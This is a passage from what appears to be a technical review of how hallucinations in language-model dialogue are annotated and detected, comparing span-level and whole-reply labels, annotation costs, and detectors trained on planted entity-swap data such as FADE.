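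Agreement on spans can be higher or lower than agreement on whole replies, depending on what the annotators disagree about, so the scores of 0.72 and 0.73 do not show that people find the two equally easy to agree on. In the hypothetical cases below, two annotators read ten replies of 13 words each.

| What they mark | Alpha on replies | Alpha on words |
|---|---|---|
| Both flag the same four replies, but one marks three words in each and the other marks those three and two more | 1.00 | 0.72 |
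| Both mark the same six words in each of four replies, and one also marks a single word in three other replies | 0.42 | 0.93 |

Annotators who disagree about where an error starts or ends can still agree that the reply contains one, so these disputes lower only word-level agreement. Disputes about trivial errors mainly lower reply-level agreement, because marking one extra word changes the label of the whole reply. The two samples in Dziri and colleagues also differ in content, since one mixes replies from five decoding methods and the other has only replies from greedy decoding.

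### Agreement on spans outside dialogue

*RAGTruth* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) measured agreement at both levels on the same texts. Annotators with degrees in English, communications or a related field marked hallucinated spans in 17,790 responses from six language models, which answered questions, summarized news and described businesses from structured data. Each annotator saw the source and all six responses on one page and sorted the marked spans by type. Two annotators worked on every response independently, and a third reviewed it if they differed considerably.

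The two annotators agreed on 91.8% of responses and 78.8% of spans, before any correction for chance. The final labels class 43.1% of responses as hallucinated, and two people guessing at that rate would agree on about 51% of them. On that assumption, chance-corrected agreement on responses is roughly 0.83, which is good for this kind of work. The span figure is harder to correct because chance agreement depends on how long the spans are and how much overlap counts as a match. Lower agreement on spans is expected, since two people have to notice the same error and also agree on where it is.

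*SemEval-2025 Task 3* (2025) describes Mu-SHROOM, a dataset of answers in 14 languages. Under its guidelines, annotators mark as little text as possible. The dataset keeps their disagreements as graded labels, so a word marked by two of three annotators scores 0.67. A second set of labels includes only the words that the majority marked. The organisers measure agreement by intersection over union. With more than two annotators, one way to do this is to divide the amount of text that everybody marked by the amount that anybody marked. Adding an annotator can lower this score but never raise it, so scores from groups of different sizes are hard to compare.

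Bao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *FaithBench*, report agreement of a third sort. Their annotators, most of them specialists in hallucination detection, marked spans in 660 summaries and labelled each one by severity:

- Questionable: people may differ on whether it is a hallucination at all.
- Benign: clearly a hallucination, but common sense, reasoning or world knowledge supports it and a reader would accept it.
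- Unwanted: clearly a hallucination, and not benign.

Bao and colleagues computed alpha from the worst label each annotator gave in a summary. Two annotators who marked different words but gave them the same severity therefore count as agreeing completely, so alpha measures agreement on responses even though the annotators labeled spans. Alpha was 0.748 for the consistent and unwanted classes. It was 0.679 when benign summaries counted as consistent, and 0.58 with questionable as a third class.

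These values were also measured after discussion. When the annotators first worked alone, alpha was as low as 0 in some cases. They then met to resolve their differences, although they could keep their original labels. The low initial agreement is not surprising, because Bao and colleagues had deliberately chosen summaries on which automatic detectors disagreed. Because 0.748 was reached after discussion, it is not comparable with the 0.72 from crowdworkers who never spoke to each other.

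### One error, different words

An example in RAGTruth shows how annotators could disagree about where a hallucination starts and ends. The source recommends having a 3D ultrasound between 20 and 32 weeks of pregnancy, with the best pictures between 24 and 30 weeks. The response advises booking the scan "between 20 and 32 weeks of pregnancy for the best pictures". RAGTruth marks all 11 quoted words as a conflict with the source.

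Annotators told to mark as little as possible would not mark that span, and they could still disagree with each other. Suppose Ann corrects the dates and marks only "20" and "32". Ben keeps the dates, because the source does recommend them, and changes "the best pictures" to "good pictures", so he marks "the best". Both have found the error and marked two words, but their annotations don't overlap. Each has an intersection over union of 0.18 with the published span. All three annotations give the same response-level label.

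Majority voting does not resolve this well. If the published span came from a third annotator, the majority would have marked "20", "32" and "the best", a set of fragments that none of the three chose. Graded labels reflect the annotators' choices more accurately, with 0.67 for those four words and 0.33 for the other seven. A detector that flagged the full phrase would lose precision against the majority labels, even though one annotator had marked the same phrase.

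Real annotations contain the same problem. In a record from *Overview of SHROOM-Visions 2026*, a model describes a photograph of a protest and suggests that a smiley face on a banner may symbolize "positive values or demands". Two annotators marked the whole phrase, and the third marked only "positive". In an earlier sentence about mathematical symbols on the banner, one annotator started the span at the verb "includes" and another started one word later.

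Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Annotating Hallucinations in Question-Answering using Rewriting*, found similar inconsistencies in the Chinese part of Mu-SHROOM. Annotators treated percent signs and brackets differently, and in one answer the labels covered only the first two characters of the three-character word for "producer". For 150 of the answers, the researchers instead had participants correct the text in a word processor, and counted whatever they deleted as hallucinated. Four people rewrote each answer, two checking facts with Google and two with GPT-4o.

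Agreement on individual tokens averaged 0.756 with rewriting and 0.462 with the original span labels. Counting only tokens that every annotator had marked, rewriting yielded 157 hallucinated tokens per answer and span labelling yielded 30. Counting tokens marked by at least half the annotators narrowed the gap, to 269 and 195.

This is the closest thing to a controlled comparison of two fine-grained methods, but several things differed besides the method. The original annotators could consult only Wikipedia, and up to six of them worked on each answer, which makes unanimity harder to reach than with four. The agreement score is not corrected for chance, so it rises when everyone deletes most of the text. The span score of 0.462 is also strangely low, because people who marked tokens at random, all at the same rate, would agree on at least half of them. Either some annotators marked far more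 than others, or the conversion from graded labels introduced an error.

Participants also delete text that isn't hallucinated. In one answer, a model wrongly names Sex, Lies, and Videotape as David Sandberg's first film and adds that it won the Palme d'Or. A participant replaced the title and deleted the sentence about the prize. The film did win the Palme d'Or, but that fact didn't belong in the corrected answer. Rewriting may therefore be better for identifying what needs to change in an answer than for identifying which words are false.

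### Whole labels that overlook errors

Annotators who label a whole response do not have to agree on where a hallucination starts and ends. However, their labels may not follow the any-token rule, because people can call a mostly accurate text faithful. Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026), in *Averaging Bias*, tested this on four collections of summaries in which each summary had one label. They had five language models judge every sentence separately, then checked whether the minimum or the mean of those judgements correlated better with the existing labels. The minimum follows the strict rule and calls a summary unfaithful if any sentence is, while the mean gives partial credit.

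The mean did better than the minimum with all five models on two collections, and with three of the five on the others. An inaccurate judge could also produce this pattern, since one false alarm changes the minimum completely but moves the mean only a little. Zhang and colleagues therefore had a person label 492 sentences and calculated how inaccurate a judge could be before the test stopped working, and found that all five models were accurate enough.

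More direct evidence comes from summaries that were labelled "faithful" even though all five models flagged at least one sentence. These made up 40% of the faithful summaries in a collection called AggreFact-Other, and between 2% and 14% in the other collections. An annotator reviewed a sample and confirmed 61 of the 78 flagged sentences as errors. In AggreFact-Other, the count was 22 of 28 sentences, from at most 25 summaries. At that rate, roughly three in ten of the summaries labelled faithful in AggreFact-Other would contain a real error.

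The result for HaluEval, one of the two collections where the mean always won, needs a different explanation. Its "faithful" summaries are reference summaries from news sites, paired with altered versions. Nobody read the references and judged them good enough overall, so errors in them, including stray website text, are evidence of noisy references and not of how annotators think.

AggreFact-Other is the stronger case, and it matters for dialogue because its summaries average only 2.1 sentences, about the length of the Dahl reply. Evidently, annotators do not always check even short texts carefully. Dialogue annotators may do better when asked explicitly about hallucination and given two triples as the source instead of an article, but Dziri and colleagues did not compare their whole-reply labels with span labels on the same replies.

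### Measured and asserted costs

Papers often give the expense of annotation as a reason for generating data automatically. Few of them measure it.

Liu and colleagues found that participants took 61 minutes on average to rewrite 15 answers, or about four minutes per answer. Whether they used Google or GPT-4o made almost no difference to the time. Each participant received 40 yuan (about $5.50), so four versions of each of the 150 answers cost about $220 in pay, or $1.47 per answer.

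In *SemEval-2024 Shared Task 6* (2024), five annotators per item judged whether a short output as a whole, such as a translation or a definition, followed from a reference text, and the majority set the label. The five fastest people finished in under 3.5 minutes. The organisers reviewed 200 annotations by ten people, including those five, and found them all reasonable. Each person probably labelled 20 items, so the fastest five took about ten seconds per item.

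The difference between four minutes and ten seconds does not show how much longer finer labels take, because the slower task also involved long answers, web searches and writing corrections. The faster task supplied the reference text, and its ten seconds is the time of the quickest annotators, not the average.

| Claim about cost | Basis |
|---|---|
| Rewriting takes about four minutes per answer (Liu and colleagues) | measured, 40 participants |
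| The fastest whole judgements take about ten seconds (*SemEval-2024 Shared Task 6*) | measured total, fastest five only; time per item inferred |
| 21% of crowd tasks were unusable (Das and colleagues) | measured |
| Span annotators earned $25 an hour (Niu and colleagues) | reported pay, with no hours |
| Human annotation is "expensive and often inaccurate" (Das and colleagues) | expense asserted |
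| Annotation needs a "tremendous amount of labor" (Bao and colleagues) | asserted |

RAGTruth had two annotators read each response, for a total of 35,580 readings. At its hourly rate, each minute per reading adds about $15,000 to the cost, before any third reviews.

None of these studies timed both span labeling and whole-text labeling on the same texts. Whole-text labels are very plausibly cheaper, since they require strictly less work, but the size of the saving is unknown.

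### What a fixed budget buys

The saving may be smaller than it seems. To call a reply clean under the any-token rule, an annotator has to check all of it, and a clean reply has no spans to mark. The extra work arises only in hallucinated replies. If checking a reply takes time $t$, marking the errors in a hallucinated one takes a further $m$, and a share $h$ of replies are hallucinated, then span labels cost

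$$1 + \frac{hm}{t}$$

times as much as whole labels. Suppose marking takes as long as checking. At the 21% rate for greedy GPT-2 replies, spans would cost 21% more, and at RAGTruth's 43% they would cost 43% more. The real ratio could be higher, because someone giving a whole label can stop at the first error. It would also be higher if whole-label annotators skim, as the summaries in Zhang and colleagues suggest, but then part of the saving comes from missing errors.

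How much the extra cost of span labels matters depends on the purpose. Suppose a team wants to estimate how often a chatbot hallucinates, and the true rate is 20%. Labeling 1,000 replies as wholes would give a margin of error of 2.5 percentage points. If span labels cost 21% more, the same budget would cover 826 replies and give a margin of 2.7 points, only slightly wider. If they cost four times as much, it would cover 250 replies and give a margin of 5 points. In that case, whole-reply labels are clearly better for estimating a rate, and the larger number of examples could also help train an utterance-level detector.

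Spans are easier for other people to check and reuse than labels on whole replies. A reviewer who sees only "hallucinated" has to search the reply again, but can compare a marked title directly with the triples. In FaithBench, annotators could also link a span to the relevant source passage and explain their reasoning. This makes mistakes easier to find, but Huang and Lane's error analysis suggests that span datasets still contain many.

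Marking spans with severity labels also lets researchers change the definition of hallucination after annotation. On FaithBench's deliberately difficult summaries, counting all marked spans instead of only unwanted ones raises Claude 3.5 Sonnet's hallucination rate from 49% to 84% and moves it from fourth to seventh among the ten models. Niu and colleagues tag spans that are absent from the source but may be true, so a user who cares only about factuality can exclude them. If each response had only a yes or no label, either change would require someone to read everything again.

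The flexibility of span annotation is probably worth a moderate extra cost for a dataset that many people will use, provided the guidelines define where spans begin and end and the dataset keeps each annotator's marks. Whole-utterance labels are better for a one-off estimate of a hallucination rate, and they are also necessary for recording omissions.

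## Experiments with planted entity errors in knowledge-graph dialogue

A detector needs thousands of labelled training examples, and human span labels are slow to collect, so researchers have planted the errors themselves. A program replaces a name in a human-written reply and records which words it changed. Those words are labelled as hallucinated tokens, and any reply that contains one is labelled as hallucinated. Das and colleagues trained and scored both a token-level and an utterance-level detector on such data, which makes their work the most direct comparison of the two tasks within dialogue. The rest of this section gives F1, precision and recall on a scale of 0 to 100.

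### The critic in Neural Path Hunter

Dziri and colleagues planted errors in OpenDialKG in 2021. They wanted a detector, which they call a critic, to mark the wrong names in a chatbot's reply so that a second stage could replace them with names from the knowledge graph. They made its training data by altering the human replies in two ways:

- An extrinsic swap replaces an entity with another of the same type, such as one person with another, that does not occur in the part of the graph around the conversation.
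- An intrinsic swap exchanges the subject and object of a triple. Given "Crescendo, written by, Becca Fitzpatrick", the reply "Crescendo was written by Becca Fitzpatrick" becomes "Becca Fitzpatrick was written by Crescendo".

The full training set had 60% extrinsic and 40% intrinsic swaps. Dziri and colleagues then tested the critic on the 500 GPT-2 replies in which annotators had marked the hallucinated spans, so the test errors were GPT-2's own rather than planted.

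| Planted errors in the training data | Token-level F1 on real errors |
|---|---|
| Intrinsic only | 37.7 |
| Extrinsic only | 55.8 |
| Both | 70.4 |

When trained on both kinds of swap, the critic had a precision of about 83 and a recall of about 61, so it missed roughly four in ten of the errors that people had marked. Most of GPT-2's errors were extrinsic, which probably explains why extrinsic swaps alone worked better than intrinsic swaps alone. Intrinsic errors were rare in these replies, so this doesn't explain the further gain of nearly 15 points from using both. Perhaps a critic trained on only one kind of swap learns a shortcut, such as flagging any name missing from the triples, and adding the other kind makes that shortcut less useful.

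### The eight kinds of error in FADE

Das and colleagues thought that these swaps would miss subtler errors, because a model often picks a wrong name that closely resembles the right one. At the end of 2022 they presented FADE (FActual Dialogue Hallucination DEtection Dataset), which has eight kinds of planted error. In their example, a user asks who directed The Dark Knight and what else he made that is unrelated to Batman. The correct reply is "Christopher Nolan was the director. He also directed Insomnia and Inception."

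| Kind of error | What replaces "Christopher Nolan" | How the replacement relates to the original | Altered replies in FADE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extrinsic-soft | Steven Spielberg | same type, similar, outside the graph | 12,752 |
| Extrinsic-hard | Joe Biden | same type, dissimilar, outside the graph | 8,540 |
| Extrinsic-grouped | Warner Bros. | related type, outside the graph | 22,858 |
| Intrinsic-soft | The Dark Knight | inside the graph, closely related | 18,560 |
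| Intrinsic-hard | United States of America | inside the graph, barely related | 18,605 |
| Intrinsic-repetitive | Batman Begins | inside the graph and already mentioned | 9,712 |
| History-corrupted extrinsic | Warner Bros. | extrinsic, after errors in earlier turns | 8,534 |
| History-corrupted intrinsic | The Dark Knight | intrinsic, after errors in earlier turns | 18,597 |

"Soft" and "hard" describe how similar the replacement is to the original, not how difficult the error is to detect. Steven Spielberg, for example, is a soft replacement but difficult to detect, because he is also a film director and the sentence still makes sense.

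### How the program picks a replacement

For extrinsic errors, the program uses BM25, a search-engine formula that ranks a document higher the more of the query's words it contains, with rare words counting for more. Das and colleagues first sort every entity by type, such as person or organization, with an off-the-shelf tool. They then join each entity's triples into a short document and build a separate search index for each type. To replace Christopher Nolan, the program turns each triple about him into three queries, each with the subject, relation and object in a different order. It runs these queries on the index of people and averages each person's scores. The highest-scoring person is the soft replacement and the lowest-scoring is the hard one. For a grouped error, the program searches the index of a related type instead and takes the best match.

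The program then skips any candidate that is the original entity, occurs in the conversation or is directly linked to the original in the graph.

Intrinsic replacements have to come from the graph immediately around the original entity, which is often small. There the program combines BM25 with a measure of meaning. It represents the original triple as a vector, a list of numbers derived from GPT-2's internal state:

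$$\mathbf{q} = w_s\mathbf{v}_s + w_r\mathbf{v}_r + w_o\mathbf{v}_o, \qquad w_x = \frac{\varepsilon}{\varepsilon + p_x}.$$

Here $s$, $r$ and $o$ stand for the subject, relation and object. Each term $x$ has a vector $\mathbf{v}_x$ and a weight $w_x$, which depends on how common the term is, $p_x$. Das and colleagues set $\varepsilon$ to 0.0002. A term with a probability of 0.00001 then has a weight of 0.95, while one with a probability of 0.01 has a weight of 0.02, so common terms hardly count. Each nearby triple gets a similar vector $\mathbf{n}$, and its score is

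$$\beta \cos(\mathbf{q}, \mathbf{n}) + (1-\beta)\,\text{BM25},$$

where the cosine measures how closely the two vectors point in the same direction and $\beta$ sets the balance between the two parts. A soft replacement is the subject or object of the highest-scoring triple, and a hard one comes from the lowest-scoring triple. A repetitive replacement is the best-scoring entity that already occurs in the conversation.

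To create history-corrupted errors, the program first alters entities in at least half of the last few turns, then alters the reply.

### The mixed datasets and the two detectors

Every version of FADE starts from the same 77,430 replies. The program can alter a reply only if it includes an entity with a valid path in the graph, so 11% to 30% of the replies in each single-error dataset contain an error.

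Real conversations contain errors of several kinds, so Das and colleagues also made four mixed datasets. In "observed", the errors are planted, despite the name, but their proportions follow those in the team's human study of GPT-2. About 72% of replies are clean, 12.5% have an extrinsic-soft error, 6.4% have an extrinsic-hard one, and small shares have the other kinds. In "balanced", half the replies are clean and the other half are divided equally among the eight kinds of error. "Extrinsic+" and "intrinsic+" have fewer clean replies and more errors of the type in their names.

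Das and colleagues built both detectors by fine-tuning small pretrained language models (BERT, RoBERTa or XLNet, with 110 to 125 million parameters) on a quarter of the data. They split the rest equally between validation and testing. Each detector takes the last four turns of the conversation, the triples and the reply as input, and turns every token into a vector.

The utterance-level detector then applies max pooling, which keeps the largest value at each position across all the vectors. A small network converts the result into one yes-or-no answer. Max pooling suits the any-token rule fairly well, since a strong signal from a single token can remain in the pooled vector and determine the answer. The token-level detector skips pooling and gives each token one of the five BILOU tags.

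### The scores

The table lists the model with the highest token-level F1 on each test set. Das and colleagues do not give the share of hallucinated replies in each test set, but it can be calculated from their reported precision, recall and AUC.

| Test set | Replies hallucinated | Utterance F1 from flagging every reply | Token F1 | Utterance F1 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extrinsic-soft | 17% | 30 | 64.1 | 74.8 | 10.7 |
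| Extrinsic-hard | 12% | 21 | 72.1 | 87.4 | 15.2 |
| Extrinsic-grouped | 31% | 47 | 80.7 | 91.3 | 10.6 |
| History-corrupted extrinsic | 12% | 21 | 72.4 | 88.1 | 15.7 |
| Intrinsic-soft | 25% | 40 | 78.8 | 87.1 | 8.3 |
| Intrinsic-hard | 25% | 40 | 84.4 | 90.9 | 6.4 |
| Intrinsic-repetitive | 13% | 24 | 82.7 | 88.0 | 5.3 |
| History-corrupted intrinsic | 25% | 40 | 83.7 | 91.3 | 7.6 |
| Observed mix | 30% | 46 | 63.4 | 77.7 | 14.3 |
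| Balanced mix | 53% | 69 | 73.4 | 88.2 | 14.8 |
| Intrinsic+ mix | 62% | 77 | 75.1 | 90.2 | 15.1 |
| Extrinsic+ mix | 65% | 79 | 75.6 | 90.8 | 15.2 |

The utterance-level detector has a higher F1 than the token-level detector on all 12 test sets, by 5 to 16 points. Extrinsic-soft errors are the hardest of the eight kinds to detect at both levels. They were also the most common kind in GPT-2's own replies, so the averages across kinds overstate how well the detectors would work on that model's output.

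Das and colleagues attribute the better results on intrinsic errors to the supplied knowledge, which contains the misused entities. A simpler explanation is the way they choose replacements. An entity directly linked to a film director is usually a film, a country or a profession, so replacing the director's name produces replies such as "United States of America was the director", which a detector can reject without using the triples.

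### What the token-level score counts

Das and colleagues never state whether their token-level F1 counts tokens or whole names, which matters for a name with several tokens, such as "United States of America". The public code for the earlier critic doesn't settle this, because Dziri and colleagues call the critic "token-level" in one line of the documentation and "entity-level" in another, and the instructions include no scoring step.

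The "token-level" F1 in FADE is almost certainly an entity-level F1, probably with credit only for exact boundaries, as is usual for BILOU taggers. Das and colleagues print some results to eight decimal places, which is precise enough to recover the underlying counts. On the intrinsic-repetitive test set, RoBERTa's token-level recall is 0.82644857, or 2,981/3,607, and its utterance-level recall is 0.86553923, or 3,122/3,607. The denominators match because every altered reply in that set has exactly one altered entity. If the token-level score counted words or pieces of words, its denominator would be much larger, since most of the names have more than one word.

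The same arithmetic recovers the counts behind other scores:

| | Intrinsic-repetitive | Extrinsic-soft | Observed mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated replies | 3,607 | 4,695 | 7,991 |
| Altered entities | 3,607 | 4,904 | 11,739 |
| Entities flagged by the token-level detector | 3,602 | 4,227 | 14,180 |
| – correctly | 2,981 | 2,926 | 8,221 |
| Replies flagged by the utterance-level detector | 3,488 | 3,941 | 9,642 |
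| – correctly | 3,122 | 3,230 | 6,851 |

### What the gap shows

Despite this gap, either detector could be better at identifying hallucinated replies. On the intrinsic-repetitive set, the token-level detector marked the right entity in 2,981 replies and made 621 wrong flags. If each wrong flag fell in a different clean reply, the any-token rule would give this detector an utterance-level F1 of 82.7. But some wrong flags may be near misses, such as marking "Batman" instead of "Batman Begins", which count as errors at the entity level but still correctly identify the reply as hallucinated. If nearly all the wrong flags were of this sort, the detector's utterance-level F1 would be close to 100. The utterance-level detector scored 88.0, which is between these two values. Converting the token labels into utterance labels would settle the question, but Das and colleagues do not report that score.

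Replies with several errors widen the gap between the two detectors' scores. In the extrinsic-hard set, altered replies contain 2.4 altered entities on average. The token-level detector has to find all of them for a perfect score, while the utterance-level detector makes only one decision per reply. The token-level detector found 72% of the altered entities. If it found each one independently, it would flag at least one in about 95% of the altered replies, compared with the 88% that the utterance-level detector caught. The true figure is probably lower, because when one error in a reply is hard to detect, the others may be too. The token-level detector also made more than 2,000 wrong flags on this set, and any in unaltered replies would count as false alarms if it were used to classify whole replies.

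The gap generally grows with the number of errors per reply. It is 5 to 8 points in the four intrinsic sets, where almost no reply has more than one altered entity, and 15 to 16 points in the extrinsic-hard set and its history-corrupted counterpart, where nearly all altered replies have several. Extrinsic-soft errors don't fit this pattern, because the gap is nearly 11 points even though only 4% of those replies have several altered entities. It therefore seems harder to locate a subtle error than to recognize that a reply contains one.

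Base rates also distort the comparison between token-level and utterance-level F1. On the extrinsic+ mix, flagging every reply gives an utterance-level F1 of 79, whereas tagging every word of a reply as one long span would match almost no entity and give a token-level F1 close to zero. Das and colleagues present the extrinsic+ scores, 75.6 at token level and 90.8 at utterance level, as their main result. The utterance-level detector wrongly flagged 27% of the clean replies, and its balanced accuracy was 84, compared with 93 for the detector on the extrinsic-hard set. The extrinsic-hard F1 is lower, at 87.4, only because hallucinated replies are much rarer in that set.

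Part of the gap reflects a real difference in difficulty, since identifying which name is wrong takes more information than detecting that something is wrong. On the intrinsic-repetitive set, which has equal numbers of replies and altered entities, the utterance-level detector still got 141 more right than the token-level detector. These results can't show how much of the remaining gap comes from the harder task and how much from stricter scoring.

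### Contradictory verdicts

Das and colleagues list contradictions between their two detectors as the paper's first limitation, but do not say exactly how often they occur. The detectors have separate weights and were trained separately, with four passes over the data for the token-level detector and ten for the utterance-level detector.

The two detectors contradict each other when the token-level detector marks "Steven Spielberg" in a reply that the utterance-level detector passes as clean, or when the utterance-level detector flags a reply in which no word is marked. Neither combination can occur in the gold labels, because the any-token rule labels a reply as hallucinated exactly when at least one of its tokens is. At least one detector must therefore be wrong in each case, though the rule doesn't determine which. Developers can accept a flag from either detector to miss fewer errors,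 or require both to reduce false alarms.

A system can also be unhelpful without contradicting itself. On the intrinsic-repetitive set, the utterance-level detector correctly flagged 3,122 replies, but the token-level detector marked the right entity in only 2,981. For at least 141 replies, a user who saw both outputs would know the reply contained an error but would see either no words marked or the wrong ones.

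### Results on human-verified replies

Das and colleagues also tested their detectors on 500 replies that people had checked: 300 FADE replies whose labels crowdworkers reviewed and 200 GPT-2 replies from the human study. Dziri and colleagues used a different set of 500 replies.

| Training data | Token F1 | Utterance F1 |
|---|---|---|
| MNLI (general sentence pairs) | – | 12.5 |
| BEGIN | – | 15.4 |
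| FaithDial | – | 22.1 |
| The swaps of Dziri and colleagues | 68.2 | 83.8 |
| FADE, observed mix | 70.3 | 90.2 |
| FADE, balanced mix | 78.6 | 92.3 |
| FADE, intrinsic+ mix | 84.3 | 93.0 |
| FADE, extrinsic+ mix | 85.7 | 94.0 |

The best FADE detector beats the detector trained on the earlier swaps by 17.5 points on tokens and 10.2 on utterances, even though it is a smaller model. However, the test favored it, because the program that made its training data also made 300 of the 500 test replies. Das and colleagues don't report results separately for the 200 real replies, so it's unclear how much of the lead would remain on errors that a chatbot made by itself.

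The detectors also did better on the 500 checked replies than on their own test sets. Token-level F1 for the extrinsic+ detector rose from 75.6 to 85.7. Checking may have removed doubtful labels, or the 500 replies may contain a higher share of hallucinations; the paper doesn't report the share. Training and test replies may also overlap across mixes, because all the mixes come from the same conversations and Das and colleagues describe no check that a reply in one mix's test set was absent from another's training set.

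Training on the extrinsic+ mix instead of the observed mix raised token F1 by 15.4 points but utterance F1 by only 3.8. The extrinsic+ mix has more than twice the share of hallucinated replies, so locating errors may take more examples than noticing them, but the two mixes also contain different kinds of error.

### Weak transfer to BEGIN and FaithDial

The labels in BEGIN and FaithDial apply to whole replies, so these datasets can test only the utterance-level detector. The replies are grounded mostly in passages of text. Das and colleagues applied their detectors to both datasets without further training. The best, a larger RoBERTa trained on history-corrupted intrinsic errors, had an F1 of 55.1 on BEGIN and 71.4 on FaithDial. The same kind of model scored higher, at 61.1 and 81.6, when trained on MNLI, a general collection of sentence pairs labelled for whether one follows from the other.

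Training on MNLI gave the worst result on the human-verified set, an F1 of 12.5, but beat training on FADE on these two benchmarks. Das and colleagues conclude that models trained on the older datasets do not understand errors involving misplaced entities. The change in format could also explain the low score, since MNLI pairs ordinary sentences while the human-verified set supplies bare triples. Flagging every reply would score higher than 12.5 if even 7% of replies were hallucinated, so the MNLI model must have missed nearly all the errors.

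The results in the other direction are easier to interpret, because unfaithful replies in FaithDial include opinions and invented personal experience, such as a chatbot claiming to love surfing, which contain no misplaced names. Das and colleagues report that detectors trained on extrinsic swaps transferred worst, and they attribute this to the benchmarks' errors staying close to the supplied evidence. Their paper nevertheless concludes that the models generalize well to both benchmarks, which is weakly supported given that they scored 6 and 10 points below models trained on general-purpose data.

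### Why planted swaps suit token labelling

Planted swaps avoid most of the difficulties of labeling tokens in real text. The program records exactly where each error starts and ends, so no annotator has to choose between marking "20 and 32" and marking the whole phrase around it. Every error is a name, so a token-level detector can ignore the other words. The swaps also create no omissions, so the any-token rule always holds.

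A swapped name can also look out of place because the surrounding words were written for the original. *Domain-Specific Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) tests how well such clues reveal errors in HaluEval, whose false replies a language model wrote on instruction. A classifier trained on HaluEval had an F1 of 82 on dialogue, and 79 when the researchers withheld the supplied knowledge and left only the conversation and the reply. On question answering, F1 fell from 97 to 96. The exchange itself evidently contained most of the information the classifier needed. Das and colleagues did not run this test on FADE, but replies in which a country directs a film would presumably be at least as easy to spot without the triples. In such replies the swapped name is itself the clue, which helps a detector that has to locate the error.

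FADE's labels can also be wrong. FADE counts every unaltered reply as clean because a person wrote it, but people in OpenDialKG were free to chat without using the supplied facts. In an example from Dziri and colleagues' code documentation, the only triple lists Becca Fitzpatrick as the author of Crescendo, and the human reply adds that the book is "a young-adult fiction". Those words are unsupported under the faithfulness definition, so a detector would be right to mark them, but FADE's scoring would count this as a false alarm.

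Altered replies can also be true. Suppose the program replaces Inception in "He also directed Insomnia and Inception". It chooses the film whose triples have most in common with those of Inception, and a shared director raises the score. The check excludes entities directly linked to Inception, but another Nolan film is two links away, through Nolan. The program could therefore choose Interstellar and label a true statement as an extrinsic-soft hallucination. The reply would still be unfaithful if the supplied triples did not mention Interstellar, but an annotator who knows the film might disagree with the label, and a detector that learned about films in pretraining might not flag the reply. This may contribute to the low scores on extrinsic-soft errors.

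Real errors with vague boundaries would probably lower the entity-level score more than the utterance-level score. The gap of 5 to 16 points therefore more likely underestimates than overestimates the gap for natural replies scored in the same way.

### Later uses of the data

Zhang, Gangal and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Hallucination Detection through Perturbation-Based Synthetic Data Generation in System Responses*, tested FADE as training data for a newer chatbot. They had GPT-4 reply to OpenDialKG conversations and paid crowdworkers to judge whether the triples and the dialogue supported each reply. Their test set has 312 replies, of which 132 are hallucinated. They then trained the same small model, T5-base, on three sources of planted errors and compared macro F1, the average of the F1 for hallucinated replies and the F1 for faithful ones:

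| Training data | How the errors came about | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|
| FADE | a program swapped names in human replies | 62.5 |
| HaluEval | a language model altered human replies | 70.2 |
| Rewritten system replies | GPT-4 rewrote the chatbot's own replies | 76.2 |

The third method has noisy labels. When Zhang and colleagues checked a sample, only 51% of the rewrites meant to be faithful were faithful. The method still produced the best detector, which suggests that resemblance to the chatbot's real replies mattered more than clean labels.

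In FADE, 67.5% of the planted errors added a new entity, compared with only 5% of the chatbot's own errors. About 61% of the chatbot's errors added an attribute to an entity or changed a relation, compared with about 26% in FADE. The mismatch partly reflects the difference between GPT-2 and GPT-4, because wrong names were the main problem in the replies that Das and colleagues studied. It still matters for token labelling, because annotators have more room to disagree about which words to mark in an unsupported description of a film, such as "a critically acclaimed thriller", than in a reply that names the wrong director. Zhang and colleagues scored only whole replies, so they did not measure how well a token-level detector trained on FADE would handle such errors.

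Lewis, Perrault and colleagues (2025), in *VISTA*, tested larger models on 639 turns from the observed mix without training them on FADE. They either asked a model for a direct verdict on each turn or used one of two methods, FActScore and their own VISTA, that divide the turn into claims and check each one. GPT-5's accuracy was between 59.5% and 63.4%, depending on the method, and the best result from any model was 66.0%. The XLNet detector that Das and colleagues had trained on the observed mix was 85% accurate on its own test set. If hallucinations are about as common in the 639 turns as in the observed mix overall, labelling every turn clean would be about 70% accurate, which is better than any of the larger models did.

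XLNet, a small model from 2019, had learned to recognize the program's alterations, while the larger models were given a written definition under which any unsupported claim makes the turn unverifiable. Much of the ordinary chat that FADE labels as clean would fail that definition, so the comparison does not show that XLNet judges faithfulness better than GPT-5. Lewis and colleagues describe these turns as GPT-2 output with human-verified labels, but Das and colleagues made the observed mix from human replies and labelled it automatically.

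Relabelling supports this explanation. Three linguistics students checked 227 turns from FADE and three other dialogue datasets, claim by claim, and disagreed with the original label on 26.4% of the turns. In 86.7% of those disagreements (52 turns), the original label was "supported" and the students' label was not. Of these turns, 34 contained an unsupported or contradicted claim and 18 contained only subjective or uncertain statements. Against the new labels, GPT-5 with VISTA was 92.5% accurate, although always giving the more common label would have scored 83.3%. Lewis and colleagues acknowledge that dividing turns into claims may itself have made the students stricter.

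Other researchers still focus on names but do not plant errors by swapping them. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) uses answers written by language models. An automatic process labels the entities in these answers as supported or hallucinated, and a detector scores each token. The labels still have clear boundaries, and the errors are ones that a model actually made. However, the automatic process can mislabel an entity, a risk that planting the errors avoids.

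## Dialogue benchmarks that judge whole responses or whole conversations

Errors planted by swapping names have exact locations, but many other errors in conversation do not. A reply can ignore the user's question, contradict something said five turns earlier, or skip a required step in a procedure. A label on the whole response or conversation can record such errors even when no single word is false, but it does not record how much of the text is faulty.

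FaithDial, by Dziri and colleagues, reports how often human replies are hallucinated in three datasets of people chatting about supplied text. It separates full hallucinations, which contain nothing faithful to that text, from partial ones.

| Dataset | Full | Partial | Both together | Partial, as a share of both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wizard of Wikipedia | 19.7% | 42.3% | 62.0% | 68% |
| TopicalChat | 46.8% | 17.1% | 63.9% | 27% |
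| CMU-DoG | 61.4% | 5.1% | 66.5% | 8% |

The three datasets would look nearly the same if replies were only labeled yes or no for hallucination. However, an editor can usually keep part of a hallucinated reply from Wizard of Wikipedia, but would have to discard most hallucinated replies from CMU-DoG entirely. This is part of the reason Dziri and colleagues chose to correct Wizard of Wikipedia.

### How BEGIN and FaithDial label a response

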